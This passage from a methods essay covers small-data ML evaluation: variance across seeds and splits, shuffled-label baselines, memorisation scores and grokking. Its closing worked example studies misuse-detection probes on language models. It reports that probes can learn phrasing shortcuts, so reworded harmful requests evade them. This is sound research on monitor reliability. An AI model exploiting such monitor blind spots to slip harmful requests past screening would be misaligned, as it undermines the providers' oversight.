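| Ridge regression | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Extra Trees | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Small neural network | 2.1 | 6.7 |

Ridge regression gives the same answer every time on a fixed split, so repeating it is pointless. For the neural network, 55% of the error variance from the test sample differed from seed to seed, and 45% was common to every network trained on that split. Averaging over 20 seeds divides only the first part by 20, so about 48% of the variance remains, a 2.1-fold reduction. Averaging over a thousand seeds would increase that to only about 2.2-fold.

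The same reasoning applies to a small-data test with a large separate test set, except that the common part then comes mainly from which training examples were drawn. Each new draw can also use a new seed without extra computation, so the computing budget should go to new draws first. Running several seeds per draw is still useful for measuring how much of the spread is due to the seed.

### Failures that a single split can hide

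Repeated splitting also reveals occasional training failures. In the Yelp experiment with 3,000 reviews for training and validation, XLM-RoBERTa beat BERT on most splits. But its training sometimes failed, and the very low scores from those runs pulled its average accuracy slightly below BERT's.

A single split ranked the two networks in the same order as their average accuracies in only 24% of the 50 runs. Larger test sets did not help, reaching 18% at most, because they only gave a more precise measurement of XLM-RoBERTa's higher accuracy on that particular split. Using 20 splits raised the figure to 56%, which is still not much better than chance, because the averages were close and a few failures decided the order.

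Which network is better depends on the user. Someone who can spot a failed run and restart it might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while someone who trains a network automatically every night might prefer BERT. A report should therefore give the number of failed runs as well as the mean.

### Comparing two procedures

Suppose two trained models are tested on the same 100 images, and model A gets 85 right while model B gets 75. Their Wilson intervals, 77% to 91% and 66% to 82%, overlap, but this doesn't settle whether A is better, because an unusually hard test set would have lowered both scores.

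Only the images on which they disagree matter. Say A alone is right on 14 images and B alone on 4. For this kind of comparison, Arawjo recommends an interval by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each count. With $u = (14+1)/(100+2)$ and $v = (4+1)/(100+2)$, it is

$$(u - v) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u-v)^2}{100+2}}$$

This gives A a lead of 1 to 18 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give −1 to 21 points, which includes zero. In Arawjo's simulations of paired results, the Bonett–Price interval contained the true difference 99% of the time with 15 examples and 97% with 100. The bootstrap interval contained it 63% and 89% of the time.

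That interval compares two sets of weights. Comparing two procedures requires training each one again on new draws. With a large labelled pool, as in a test that cuts 50,000 images to 500, one can draw ten sets of 500 that don't overlap, train and tune both procedures on each set, and score them on the same large test set. Each draw gives one difference in accuracy. If the ten differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, a 95% interval for the average difference is $\bar d \pm 2.26\,s/\sqrt{10}$. With three draws and the same $s$, the multiplier rises to 4.30 and the divisor falls to $\sqrt{3}$, so the interval is about three and a half times as wide.

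It is harder when the 500 labels are all there are. Both procedures can still train and test on the same 20 random splits, but the 20 differences aren't independent. The spread between them doesn't include the luck that all the splits share, so $s^2$ estimates $\sigma^2 - \tau$ and not $\sigma^2$. Using the approximation that $\tau$ is $\sigma^2$ times the test share, the variance of the average difference becomes

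$$\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2$$

Suppose the average difference over 20 splits is 2 points and $s$ is 3 points. Ignoring the dependence gives a standard error of 0.67 points and an interval from 0.6 to 3.4, so the first procedure seems better. With the correction, the standard error is 1.64 points and the interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4. Adding more splits could not reduce the standard error below 1.5 points.

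The correction is a rough guess. If the two procedures' relative performance depends strongly on which 500 images they train on, the splits will give more similar results than the correction allows for, and the interval will still be too narrow.

Choosing the better of two procedures may be easier than proving that it is better. On the tissue images, with only 30 labelled images per experiment, DenseNet121 was on average 4.4 points more accurate than WideResNet101. A single split ranked them correctly in only 44% of experiments, probably because ties are common with six test images, while averaging over 20 splits did so in 74%. But significance tests within one set of splits detected such differences much less often, and Eve and colleagues found that more splits didn't change this. Comparing averages over 20 splits is therefore a sensible way to choose between two procedures, but weak grounds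 for claiming that one method beats another.

Even with perfect statistics, a difference on one dataset may not hold on the next. Varoquaux thinks that testing on several datasets is the only sound way to develop methods at the sample sizes usual in brain imaging, and admits that some of his own promising results didn't carry over. Making many comparisons also produces some false winners. With ten comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.5% for all ten to be right 95% of the time. This is the Šidák correction ($0.95^{1/10} \approx 0.995$), which Arawjo recommends for small samples.

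### Scores on a single few-shot task

Few-shot benchmarks usually avoid large error bars by averaging over hundreds of small tasks, so the average can be precise even though the score on each task is not. This doesn't make the score more precise for someone who has only one real task and five labelled examples per class.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) compared ways of estimating a model's accuracy on an individual task from that task's few labelled examples, and found that none was reliable. Cross-validation with few folds came closest to the true accuracy, while the bootstrap and cross-validation with many folds worked better for choosing between models. They concluded that existing benchmarks don't show how well a method will work on a particular task.

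If a classifier scores 85% on 20 labeled examples, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from 64% to 95%, even if all 20 could serve as independent test examples. With so few labels, it is better to use the next 100 for a test set than to look for a more sophisticated way to estimate accuracy.

### What to report

A reader can judge the precision of a small-data result from a few facts:

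- the number of test examples, and the number of independent items such as patients if that is smaller;
- the number of training draws, whether they overlap, and the score for each one;
- the number of seeds per draw, including any runs that failed;
- a 95% interval, with the method used and the kinds of luck it covers;
- every configuration tried, including the abandoned ones, and the data used to choose between them.

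For the running example, with invented results, the write-up could be as short as this: "Mean accuracy was 55.0% on 10,000 test images, over ten non-overlapping draws of 500 training images with one seed each. The standard deviation between draws was 1.5 points, and no runs failed. The 95% interval is 53.5% to 56.5% and allows for variation in the draws, the seeds and the test sample. We tried 51 configurations per draw and chose between them by five-fold cross-validation on the 500 images." The interval combines the standard error from the ten draws with the one from the test set, each about half a point. An interval based only on the spread between draws would leave out the test-set error, because all ten networks were tested on the same images.

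## Telling learning from memorisation

A mean accuracy of 55%, give or take 1.5 points, rules out both guessing among ten equally common classes and merely memorising the training labels. A network that did either would classify about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images correctly, give or take 60. The network in the running example classifies about 5,500 correctly.

A good held-out score shows that something from training carries over to new images, provided the test images are independent and have no near-duplicates in the training set. It doesn't rule out memorisation. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example and gives a new image the label of the most similar one, yet it can do well on new images if its measure of similarity suits the task.

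### Learning and memorising in the same network

For comparison with its random-label runs, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* trained the same networks on the true labels. Without augmentation or weight decay, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
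| Small Inception | 100.0% | 85.8% | 100.0% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0% | 52.4% | 100.0% | 10.5% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100.0% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains why the near-identical training accuracies troubled theorists. The networks fit the random labels, which they couldn't have done if they could represent only simple patterns, so limited capacity can't be why they do well on true labels.

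In another experiment, only some of the labels were random. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network thus memorised the wrong labels and learned from the right ones in the same run, so asking which of the two it did is often a mistake.

A steep fall in accuracy on small training sets isn't evidence of memorisation. Suppose a network scores 92% on new images after training on 50,000 images, and 20% after training on 500. The network trained on 50,000 had learned something about the task, because it could classify images it hadn't seen. The lower score shows that 500 images were too few for this learning procedure, perhaps because the task is hard. The clearest examples are arithmetic tasks, where a network can learn an exact rule from a few thousand examples and almost nothing from one thousand.

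### Shuffled labels as a chance baseline

The random-label experiment adapts an older statistical method, the randomisation test. For a small-data test, the useful number is the held-out score after training on shuffled labels, which is what the procedure scores when there is nothing to learn. The hypothesis under test, as given in *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), is that the inputs and labels are independent.

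To run the test, shuffle the labels among the examples, repeat the whole learning procedure and record the score, then do this $M$ times. If $k$ of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{M+1}$$

*Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) used 200 shuffles, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) points out that very small datasets also limit the p-value, because their labels can be arranged in only a few distinct ways. With three patients who have a disease and three who don't, there are only 20 ways to assign the diagnoses, so even a perfect result can't have a p-value below 0.05.

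The Parkinson's study reran all its tuning on every shuffle of the labels. A search over many settings can find one that looks good by luck, so the baseline should include the same search. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) distinguishes two tests. One keeps the trained model and shuffles only the test labels, to check whether that model beats chance. The other retrains on shuffled labels, to check whether the procedure can learn anything from this kind of data.

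Retraining takes a lot of compute, though. For the running example, 19 repeats of the 250-run search would take nearly as much as 120 training runs on the full 50,000 images, only to confirm that chance is 10%. *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022) describes a shortcut that compares shuffled lists of labels with the true list, without training any models. It approximates the full test well when all scoring uses unseen data. It is enough, for example, to find the chance level of macro-F1 when class sizes are unequal.

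Full retraining can sometimes detect leakage, but the shortcut can't. The 600 brain-wave recordings come from 30 people, 20 from each. Suppose we shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that each person's recordings still share one label, and then split the recordings at random. The diagnoses are now meaningless, but a classifier that recognises people can give each test recording the label that person had in the training set, so its AUROC will be above 0.5. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) proposes this test to detect classifiers that identify the participant instead of the disease. With a split by person, the AUROC should return to 0.5. Shuffling the labels recording by recording would hide the problem, because recognising a person would no longer reveal the label.

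One full run with shuffled labels is worth doing even when the chance level is known. If it scores well above chance, something is wrong with the split or the preprocessing. If it scores at chance and the run with real labels doesn't, the inputs and labels are related, though possibly through a shortcut that also works on the test set.

### Whether separately trained networks agree

Another check is to train several networks that differ only in their starting weights and compare their answers on new images. The answers should be similar if the training data leads all the networks to roughly the same solution. If each network has instead memorised the training labels in its own way, they should agree only on the training images.

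In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested this by training 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions: CIFAR-10 with its true labels, the same images with random labels, and images made of random pixels. All 20 networks in a condition had the same training data.

They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $M$ networks give an image the class probabilities $p_1$ to $p_M$, it is

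$$H\left(\frac{p_1+\dots+p_M}{M}\right) - \frac{H(p_1)+\dots+H(p_M)}{M}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, scaled so that ten equally likely classes have an entropy of 10. If all 20 networks are certain that an image shows a truck, the divergence is 0. If half are certain of a truck and half of a ship, their average prediction is split evenly between the two classes, and the divergence is about 3.

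Disagreement between networks trained on true labels stayed low on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images by the end of training, but on test images they grew more confident and disagreed more. Across different starting weights, their predictions for a test image were spread evenly over all ten classes. Disagreement was even higher with random pixels, close to the level expected from 20 networks whose top classes were independent of each other.

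The networks trained on random labels stayed somewhat below that level, so they had something in common, which may be structure they all picked up from the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can help a network learn a later task with real labels, though under some conditions it hurts.

This check needs no labels for the new images, which helps when labels are scarce. A simple version is to train ten networks on the same 500 images and count how often two of them choose the same class for an unlabelled image. Networks choosing at random among ten classes would agree 10% of the time. Attri and Guth cite earlier work in which the disagreement between two networks closely matched their error rate, so near-perfect agreement is unlikely with only 500 training images. Networks with 55% accuracy, for example,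 might agree on only about 55% of images.

Networks can also agree completely without having learned anything, for example if they all call every scan healthy. Ridge regression gives identical answers after every run, even when trained on shuffled labels, because it has no random starting weights. It is more informative to compare how much networks agree when trained on true labels with how much they agree when trained on shuffled ones. Attri and Guth made this comparison with one type of network and all 50,000 images, so how clear the difference is with 500 images remains to be measured.

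They did vary the training set in a separate experiment, from 3,125 to 50,000 images, to see how long the networks took to fit it. The number of passes before training accuracy reached 95% roughly followed

$$t(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With a fixed batch size, $b$ was about 75,000 in all three conditions, while $a$ was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones. At 50,000 images, the formula gives 12 passes for true labels and 36 for random ones, a ratio of about 3. At 3,125 images, it gives 34 and 59, a ratio of about 1.7. Fitting true labels faster than shuffled ones is therefore another sign of learning, but a weaker one on small sets.

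Attri and Guth found it surprising that random labels needed fewer passes in larger sets, since one random label says nothing about another. Part of the explanation may be that, with their batches of 108 images, $b/n$ passes always come to about 700 updates, so the formula amounts to a fixed start-up period followed by a fixed number of passes. But the number of passes also fell when they scaled the batch size and learning rate with the training set, and they haven't identified the cause. Each data point comes from a single run.

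### A memorisation score for each example

The checks so far treat the training set as a whole. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score for a single training example. In the notation used earlier, with training set $D$, seed $\xi$ and learning procedure $F$, the score of example $i$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{\xi}\left[F(D,\xi)(x_i) = y_i\right] - \Pr_{\xi}\left[F(D^{\setminus i},\xi)(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

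where $D^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. Suppose 100 networks train on a set that includes a photograph of a truck from directly above, and 98 of them classify it correctly. Another 100 train without it, and 20 get it right. Its score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. For an ordinary side view of a truck, the figures might be 100 and 97, for a score of 0.03.

(Research on language models often uses the word differently. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, count a passage as memorised if the model can continue it word for word.)

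Feldman proved that the average memorisation score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The test accuracy here is for a network trained on one fewer example, which makes little difference. A network with 100% training accuracy and 55% test accuracy therefore has an average score of about 0.45. If training on the full training set gives accuracies of 100% and 92%, the average score is about 0.08. So finding that a network memorises more when data is scarce usually adds no information beyond the two accuracies. The individual scores are worth computing only to find out which examples the network memorises.

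Computing them directly means retraining without each example in turn, many times over. For 50,000 examples, this would take millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a much cheaper way. They trained each network on a random 70% of the examples, so that every network left out 30% of them at once. The score for an example is then the accuracy on it among networks that trained on it, minus the accuracy among those that didn't. One set of runs gives scores for all the examples:

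```
# inside[r, i]: run r trained on example i
# right[r, i]:  run r classified example i correctly
seen = (right & inside).sum(0) / inside.sum(0)
unseen = (right & ~inside).sum(0) / (~inside).sum(0)
mem = seen - unseen
```

Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet, but a small training set needs far less computing. With 500 images, 200 runs on 350 images each take about as long as one and a half runs on the full 50,000 with the same number of passes through the data. Each image is used for training in about 140 runs and left out of about 60, which gives its score a standard error of at most 0.08, small enough to tell 0.78 from 0.03. The scores will tend to be slightly too high for a network trained on all 500 images, because these networks learn from only 350.

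Two papers save computing in other ways. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image networks in scientific fields, scores only the hardest 5% of training images, on the assumption that networks memorise few of the others. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a measure that needs only one trained network, and reports that this measure correlates with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100.

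Retraining only the last layer takes less compute but makes memorisation scores too low. Feldman and Zhang trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and fitted thousands of linear classifiers on random subsets. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network, because the frozen features had already been learned from the images each classifier left out. A pre-trained model can have the same problem. If its pre-training data included an example, leaving that example out of the 500 doesn't remove its influence on the model, and its score will be misleadingly low.

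### What the scores showed

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Some were mislabelled or very ambiguous, while others were unusual but correctly labelled. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though some were mislabelled.

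Feldman and Zhang then looked for test images that depended on a single memorised training image. Using the same runs, they measured how much each training image raised accuracy on each test image of the same class. CIFAR-100 had 1,015 pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs included 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those depended strongly on only one training image.

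Removing the memorised training example in each of these pairs, about 2% of the training set at most, lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%.

Some of this benefit is leakage. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller, and most of those pairs were unrelated photographs of similar things.

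The result also puts a rough limit on the role of single memorised images, since over 90% of the CIFAR-100 test images had no such partner. Ilyas and colleagues looked for groups of influential images in CIFAR-10 and needed larger interventions to change a typical prediction. For about half the test images, mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough.

### Why memorising rare examples can help

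Feldman disputes the usual view that memorising is at best a waste. He starts by observing that most classes are mixtures of many kinds of example, a few common and many rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, include close-ups, birds in flight and birds half hidden by leaves. A training set will contain exactly one example of some kinds, and the network may have no way to predict that example's label from the others.

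When the training data contain only one example of a kind, they don't show whether that kind will turn up again or almost never will. A learner that ignores all such examples loses the useful ones too.

Suppose 100 kinds of image each make up 1 in 500 images, 10,000 kinds each make up 1 in 50,000, and common kinds make up the rest. On average, a training set of 500 images will contain about 37 kinds from the first group and 99 from the second exactly once each. Memorising all 136 labels lets the network classify those kinds correctly. The 37 kinds cover 7.4% of new images and the 99 cover only 0.2%. If the network would otherwise guess these labels right one time in ten, memorising them adds about 6.8 percentage points to its accuracy, nearly all from the 37. But it has to memorise the other 99 too, because nothing in the training set distinguishes them from the 37.

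Feldman's theorem makes this general. In his basic model, where all labels are correct and each kind has one label, any learner's error satisfies

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot u$$

where $u$ is the expected number of one-of-a-kind training examples that the learner gets wrong, and $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

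Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. In the example above, $\tau_1$ is about $0.28/n$. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the training examples are then the only example of their kind. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 points above the lowest possible error of about 15%.

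The argument holds only if there are enough moderately rare kinds of example and the label on a lone example is more likely right than wrong. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that memorising can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far some of the theory applies to typical datasets.

A smaller training set strengthens the argument in one respect. If 1 in 1,000 images is of a certain kind, a set of 50,000 has about 50 of them, and the network can learn what they have in common. A set of 500 probably has none, and if it has any, there's a 77% chance that it has only one. In a related result, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) proves that for several simple two-class problems, an accurate learner with only a few examples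 must retain a great deal of information about them. The necessary amount falls as the number of examples grows.

### Experiments that suppress memorisation

If memorising helps, preventing it should lower accuracy. Feldman cites early evidence from training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the network. On photographs of house numbers, networks trained this way were 82.7% accurate, compared with 92.8% for networks trained without it. The method also adds noise to training, so reduced memorising may not explain the whole drop.

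Becker, Konrad and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). They gave every training image a random extra label and added a second output layer to predict it from the network's features. Since the extra label is unrelated to the image, this layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible labels, it predicted about 70% correctly.

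They then penalised the network whenever this second layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, on the full ImageNet, but fell on CIFAR-100. They suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they repeated the ImageNet experiment on random subsets. Networks trained on the smaller subsets memorised more, but suppressing memorisation helped only when a large part of the dataset remained. On a version of ImageNet with classes of very unequal size, the penalised network learned none of the classes with fewer than 80 training images.

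This fits Feldman's argument and is a warning for small-data tests, which often use 50 images per class. A training method that looks good on 50,000 images because it reduces memorisation may do harm on 500. However, when Becker and colleagues added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty raised accuracy substantially, so label quality matters too.

Applying the penalty to the last layer pushed some of the memorisation into earlier layers, so it isn't a clean way to remove memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the harm was smaller when the test set was replaced with ciFAIR-100, which has no near-duplicates of training images, so part of the harm came from leakage.

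Becker and colleagues also criticise Feldman and Zhang's score. Across CIFAR-100 images, it had a correlation of only 0.08 with how well their own layer predicted the extra label. They argue that the score measures generalisation rather than memorisation, because it depends on whether the rest of the training set is enough to classify the image. They also point out that if two similar images are unlike anything else in the set, both get low scores even if the network has memorised them, because leaving out one still leaves the other.

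The two measures seem to capture different things. Feldman and Zhang's score shows which labels a network gets right only because it trained on them, which is what memorisation means here. Becker and colleagues' layer shows how much detail about individual images the features retain, whether or not that detail is needed to get the label right.

Whether a network memorises an example depends on the rest of the training data. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack, which tries to work out what a network was trained on. Examples that had been safe then became vulnerable. Deleting the memorised images from a small training set is therefore unlikely to leave a network that memorises nothing, and may well reduce accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025)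 adds a reason to keep them, reporting experiments in which rare examples improved performance on new combinations of familiar parts.

### The critical dataset size

On some tasks, a network learns the rule only if its training set exceeds a certain size, and otherwise memorises the examples. The best evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first fits its training set perfectly but fails on new examples, then gets those right too after much more training.

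Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this with two mechanisms inside the network. One stores answers and the other computes the general rule. Both can fit the training set, but training with weight decay also penalises large weights. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights make correct answers more confident and so lower the first term, but they raise the second. Training therefore ends up favouring whichever mechanism produces confident answers with smaller weights.

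The penalty on the general rule doesn't depend on the number of training examples, because the rule already covers new ones, while the penalty on stored answers grows with every example. As an invented illustration, suppose the rule has a penalty of 700 units and each stored answer adds half a unit. Storing the answers to 500 examples then has a penalty of 250 units, which is less than the rule's, but storing 5,000 has a penalty of 2,500, which is more. The two penalties are equal at 1,400 examples, the critical size. Above that size, the network stores answers first and switches to the rule later, because the rule takes longer to learn.

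Varma and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs. To measure how large the weights must be for memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. These networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the training set grew, while networks that had learned the rule needed weights of the same size regardless of how many examples were in the training set.

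The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until they made no errors, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the pairs left out dropped from near 100% to near zero, even though the networks had seen no new or conflicting examples. As predicted, the final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

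The two mechanisms can coexist close to the critical size. At least six of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs settled at an intermediate accuracy, such as 83%.

Modular addition shows most clearly that a network's collapse on small training sets is little guide to how it performs when trained on more data, because with enough pairs it learns to add. Ungrokking also suggests that a capable pre-trained model could generalise less well if fine-tuned for too long on a few hundred examples, though these experiments don't show that this happens in practice. Scoring the model on a broader test set before and after fine-tuning would reveal any such loss.

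### How far this applies outside arithmetic

Modular addition has an exact rule, and a network either uses it or doesn't. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation needs two groups of mechanisms with nothing in between, whereas realistic tasks involve many mechanisms that differ in efficiency. A photograph classifier can learn about wheels from 100 images and about wing shapes from 1,000. Its accuracy would then change gradually with the number of training images, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 did between 10 and 1,280 images per class. Grokking also occurs without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues take as a sign that their theory is incomplete.

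Grokking isn't confined to arithmetic. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) notes that researchers have also seen it in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) compares the time a network needs to memorise with the time it needs to generalise, and uses the point where the two times cross to predict the network size at which grokking begins. Smaller networks generalise straight away because they can do that faster than they can memorise.

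Once a training set is large enough for a network to generalise, adding more data doesn't always speed up learning. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) investigates which training set size leads to the fastest generalisation, among the sizes that allow it. It cites experiments in which networks given the same training time learned parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even, from smaller sets but not from a larger one.

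A network that fails on a small set may therefore not have trained for long enough. In the arithmetic tasks, the delay before generalisation grows extremely fast as the training set shrinks, so no finite run can prove that a network would never have learned the rule. A practical compromise is to train one network on the small set for ten times as long as the rest. If its held-out accuracy stays flat, a late jump is less likely, and more data will probably help more than more training.

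### Matching results to conclusions

The table assumes a clean, independent test set unless it says otherwise.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy is well above the shuffled-label baseline | The network learned something that carries over to new examples | It may rely on a shortcut, and it may also have memorised much of the training set |
| Training accuracy is 100% and held-out accuracy is at chance | At this size, the procedure only memorises | Other settings, longer training or more data might change that |
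| Accuracy is high at 50,000 examples and near chance at 500 | 500 examples are too few for this procedure | Whether the task is hard or the settings are poor; it isn't evidence that the larger network memorised |
| The shuffled-label run scores well above chance | There is leakage, for example the same people on both sides of the split | How much of the real score is leakage |
| Networks agree on new inputs after training on true labels, but not on shuffled ones | The true labels lead to a shared solution | The shared solution may be wrong or a shortcut |
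| Networks agree equally well with true and shuffled labels | The procedure has little randomness | Whether it learned anything |
| Removing a few memorised examples lowers accuracy on similar test examples | Memorising helps with rare cases | Some of the pairs may be near-duplicates |
| Accuracy jumps at one training set size, in several training draws | There may be a critical dataset size | Unscaled inputs or a tiny last batch can produce sudden changes too |

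## A worked example: monitoring probes trained on 32 to a million labels

Companies that offer a language model to the public often want to screen requests for signs of misuse. A second language model can do this, but having it check everything can double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that scores the text using these activations. It adds very little work because the language model computes them anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that led to probes in Google's Gemini, where they help detect requests for cyberattacks.

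A new language model has different activations, so it generally needs new probes. The company can run its old labelled texts through the new model, but people may use that model differently. The company may also have no labelled texts for a new type of harm. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) points out that collecting and checking new labels may be too expensive when the model and the data change together.

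In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei tried to predict a probe's error from only the size of the language model and the number of labels, before anyone collects the labels. Their experiments also show how a good held-out score can mislead.

### The design

Wu and Wei built six datasets. The running example here is Truth, in which the probe has to tell false statements from true ones. In the other five, it has to detect an assistant agreeing with a user's false claim, content that breaks a given policy, or harmful requests that are stated plainly, placed inside a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safeguards), or hidden in a document.

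They used 20 base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The models come from five families and have between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. For each model and task, Wu and Wei trained two kinds of probe:

- The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the activations of one layer at the last token of the prompt.
- The CC++ probe comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It uses every layer, scores every token, smooths those scores and takes the highest.

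The probes were trained on ten label counts from 32 to a million, each about 3.2 times the one before. Every combination was run with three seeds, each with its own training draw, and all probes for a task were scored on the same 36,000 test examples. The CC++ probe trained for at least 12,000 steps at every label count, so that small training sets didn't also mean very short training. For the last-token probe, the layer and the strength of the penalty on the weights were selected separately for each seed, from five or more layers and eight strengths. Someone with only 32 labels would have to use those same labels to make that selection.

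The measure of error is one minus AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

### Near the ceiling at 32 labels

Wu and Wei also trained probes on 26 public safety datasets. They could compare the CC++ probe with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores how they combine, on 14 of these. With only 32 labels, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of the 14. The bag-of-words classifier scored between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

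This doesn't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, since harmful requests naturally contain different words from harmless ones. But a score of 0.90 on such a dataset can't show whether a probe has learned to recognise harm or just a few telltale words. These datasets are also poor for measuring the effect of a tenfold cut in labels, because error is already so low that extra labels can barely reduce it.

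*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what such probes learn by training them on harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless requests from another. One probe for Gemma-3-27b-it was 99.4% accurate on held-out requests from the same two datasets, but it detected 0.0% of the harmful requests in one new collection and 1.2% in another.

A language model then replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79% of the innocent versions of one dataset. When those versions were also rephrased, it flagged only 4%. The probe had evidently learned how the harmful requests in its training data were phrased.

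### Why the held-out test missed it

Phrasing was a shortcut, like the blue tint in the truck example, and a random split puts the same shortcut in the training and test sets. Suppose phrasing indicates the wrong label for a share $q$ of a collection, say 1%. A classifier that uses only phrasing then gets $1 - q$, or 99%, of the test set right, almost as much as one that detects harm perfectly.

Adding test examples from the same collection makes the 99% figure more precise but doesn't change $q$. Removing near-duplicates doesn't help either, because the two sets share similar phrasing, not particular texts.

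One remedy is to test on a dataset that contributed nothing to training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with 17 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts, leaving out each in turn. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so with a random split, a classifier could do well on these 11 just by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Leaving out a whole dataset prevents this, though it won't expose a shortcut that works in all 17.

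### Pairs that differ only in the answer

Minimal pairs are a more direct remedy. The two examples in a pair have opposite labels and are identical except for the part that decides the label. One pair from Truth is:

- "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army." (true)
- "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps." (false)

A classifier that uses only the shared text gives both statements the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. In the notation above, $q$ is 50%. The ending alone doesn't reveal the label either, because each false ending is true of someone else in the data.

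Wu and Wei generated these statements from a public database of facts, using 37 relations such as birthplace, record label and political party. They put each relation entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't succeed by learning which answers are common for a particular relation. But the 36,000 test statements come from fewer than 37 relations, so they are far from independent.

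The test set still contained some shortcuts. On the relation for given names, a classifier that saw one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 from spelling, because a person's given name often resembles their full name. Wu and Wei had removed facts in which the subject and the answer shared a whole word, but this missed near matches such as "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi". They left the test set unchanged, so the probes' scores on that relation may be too high.

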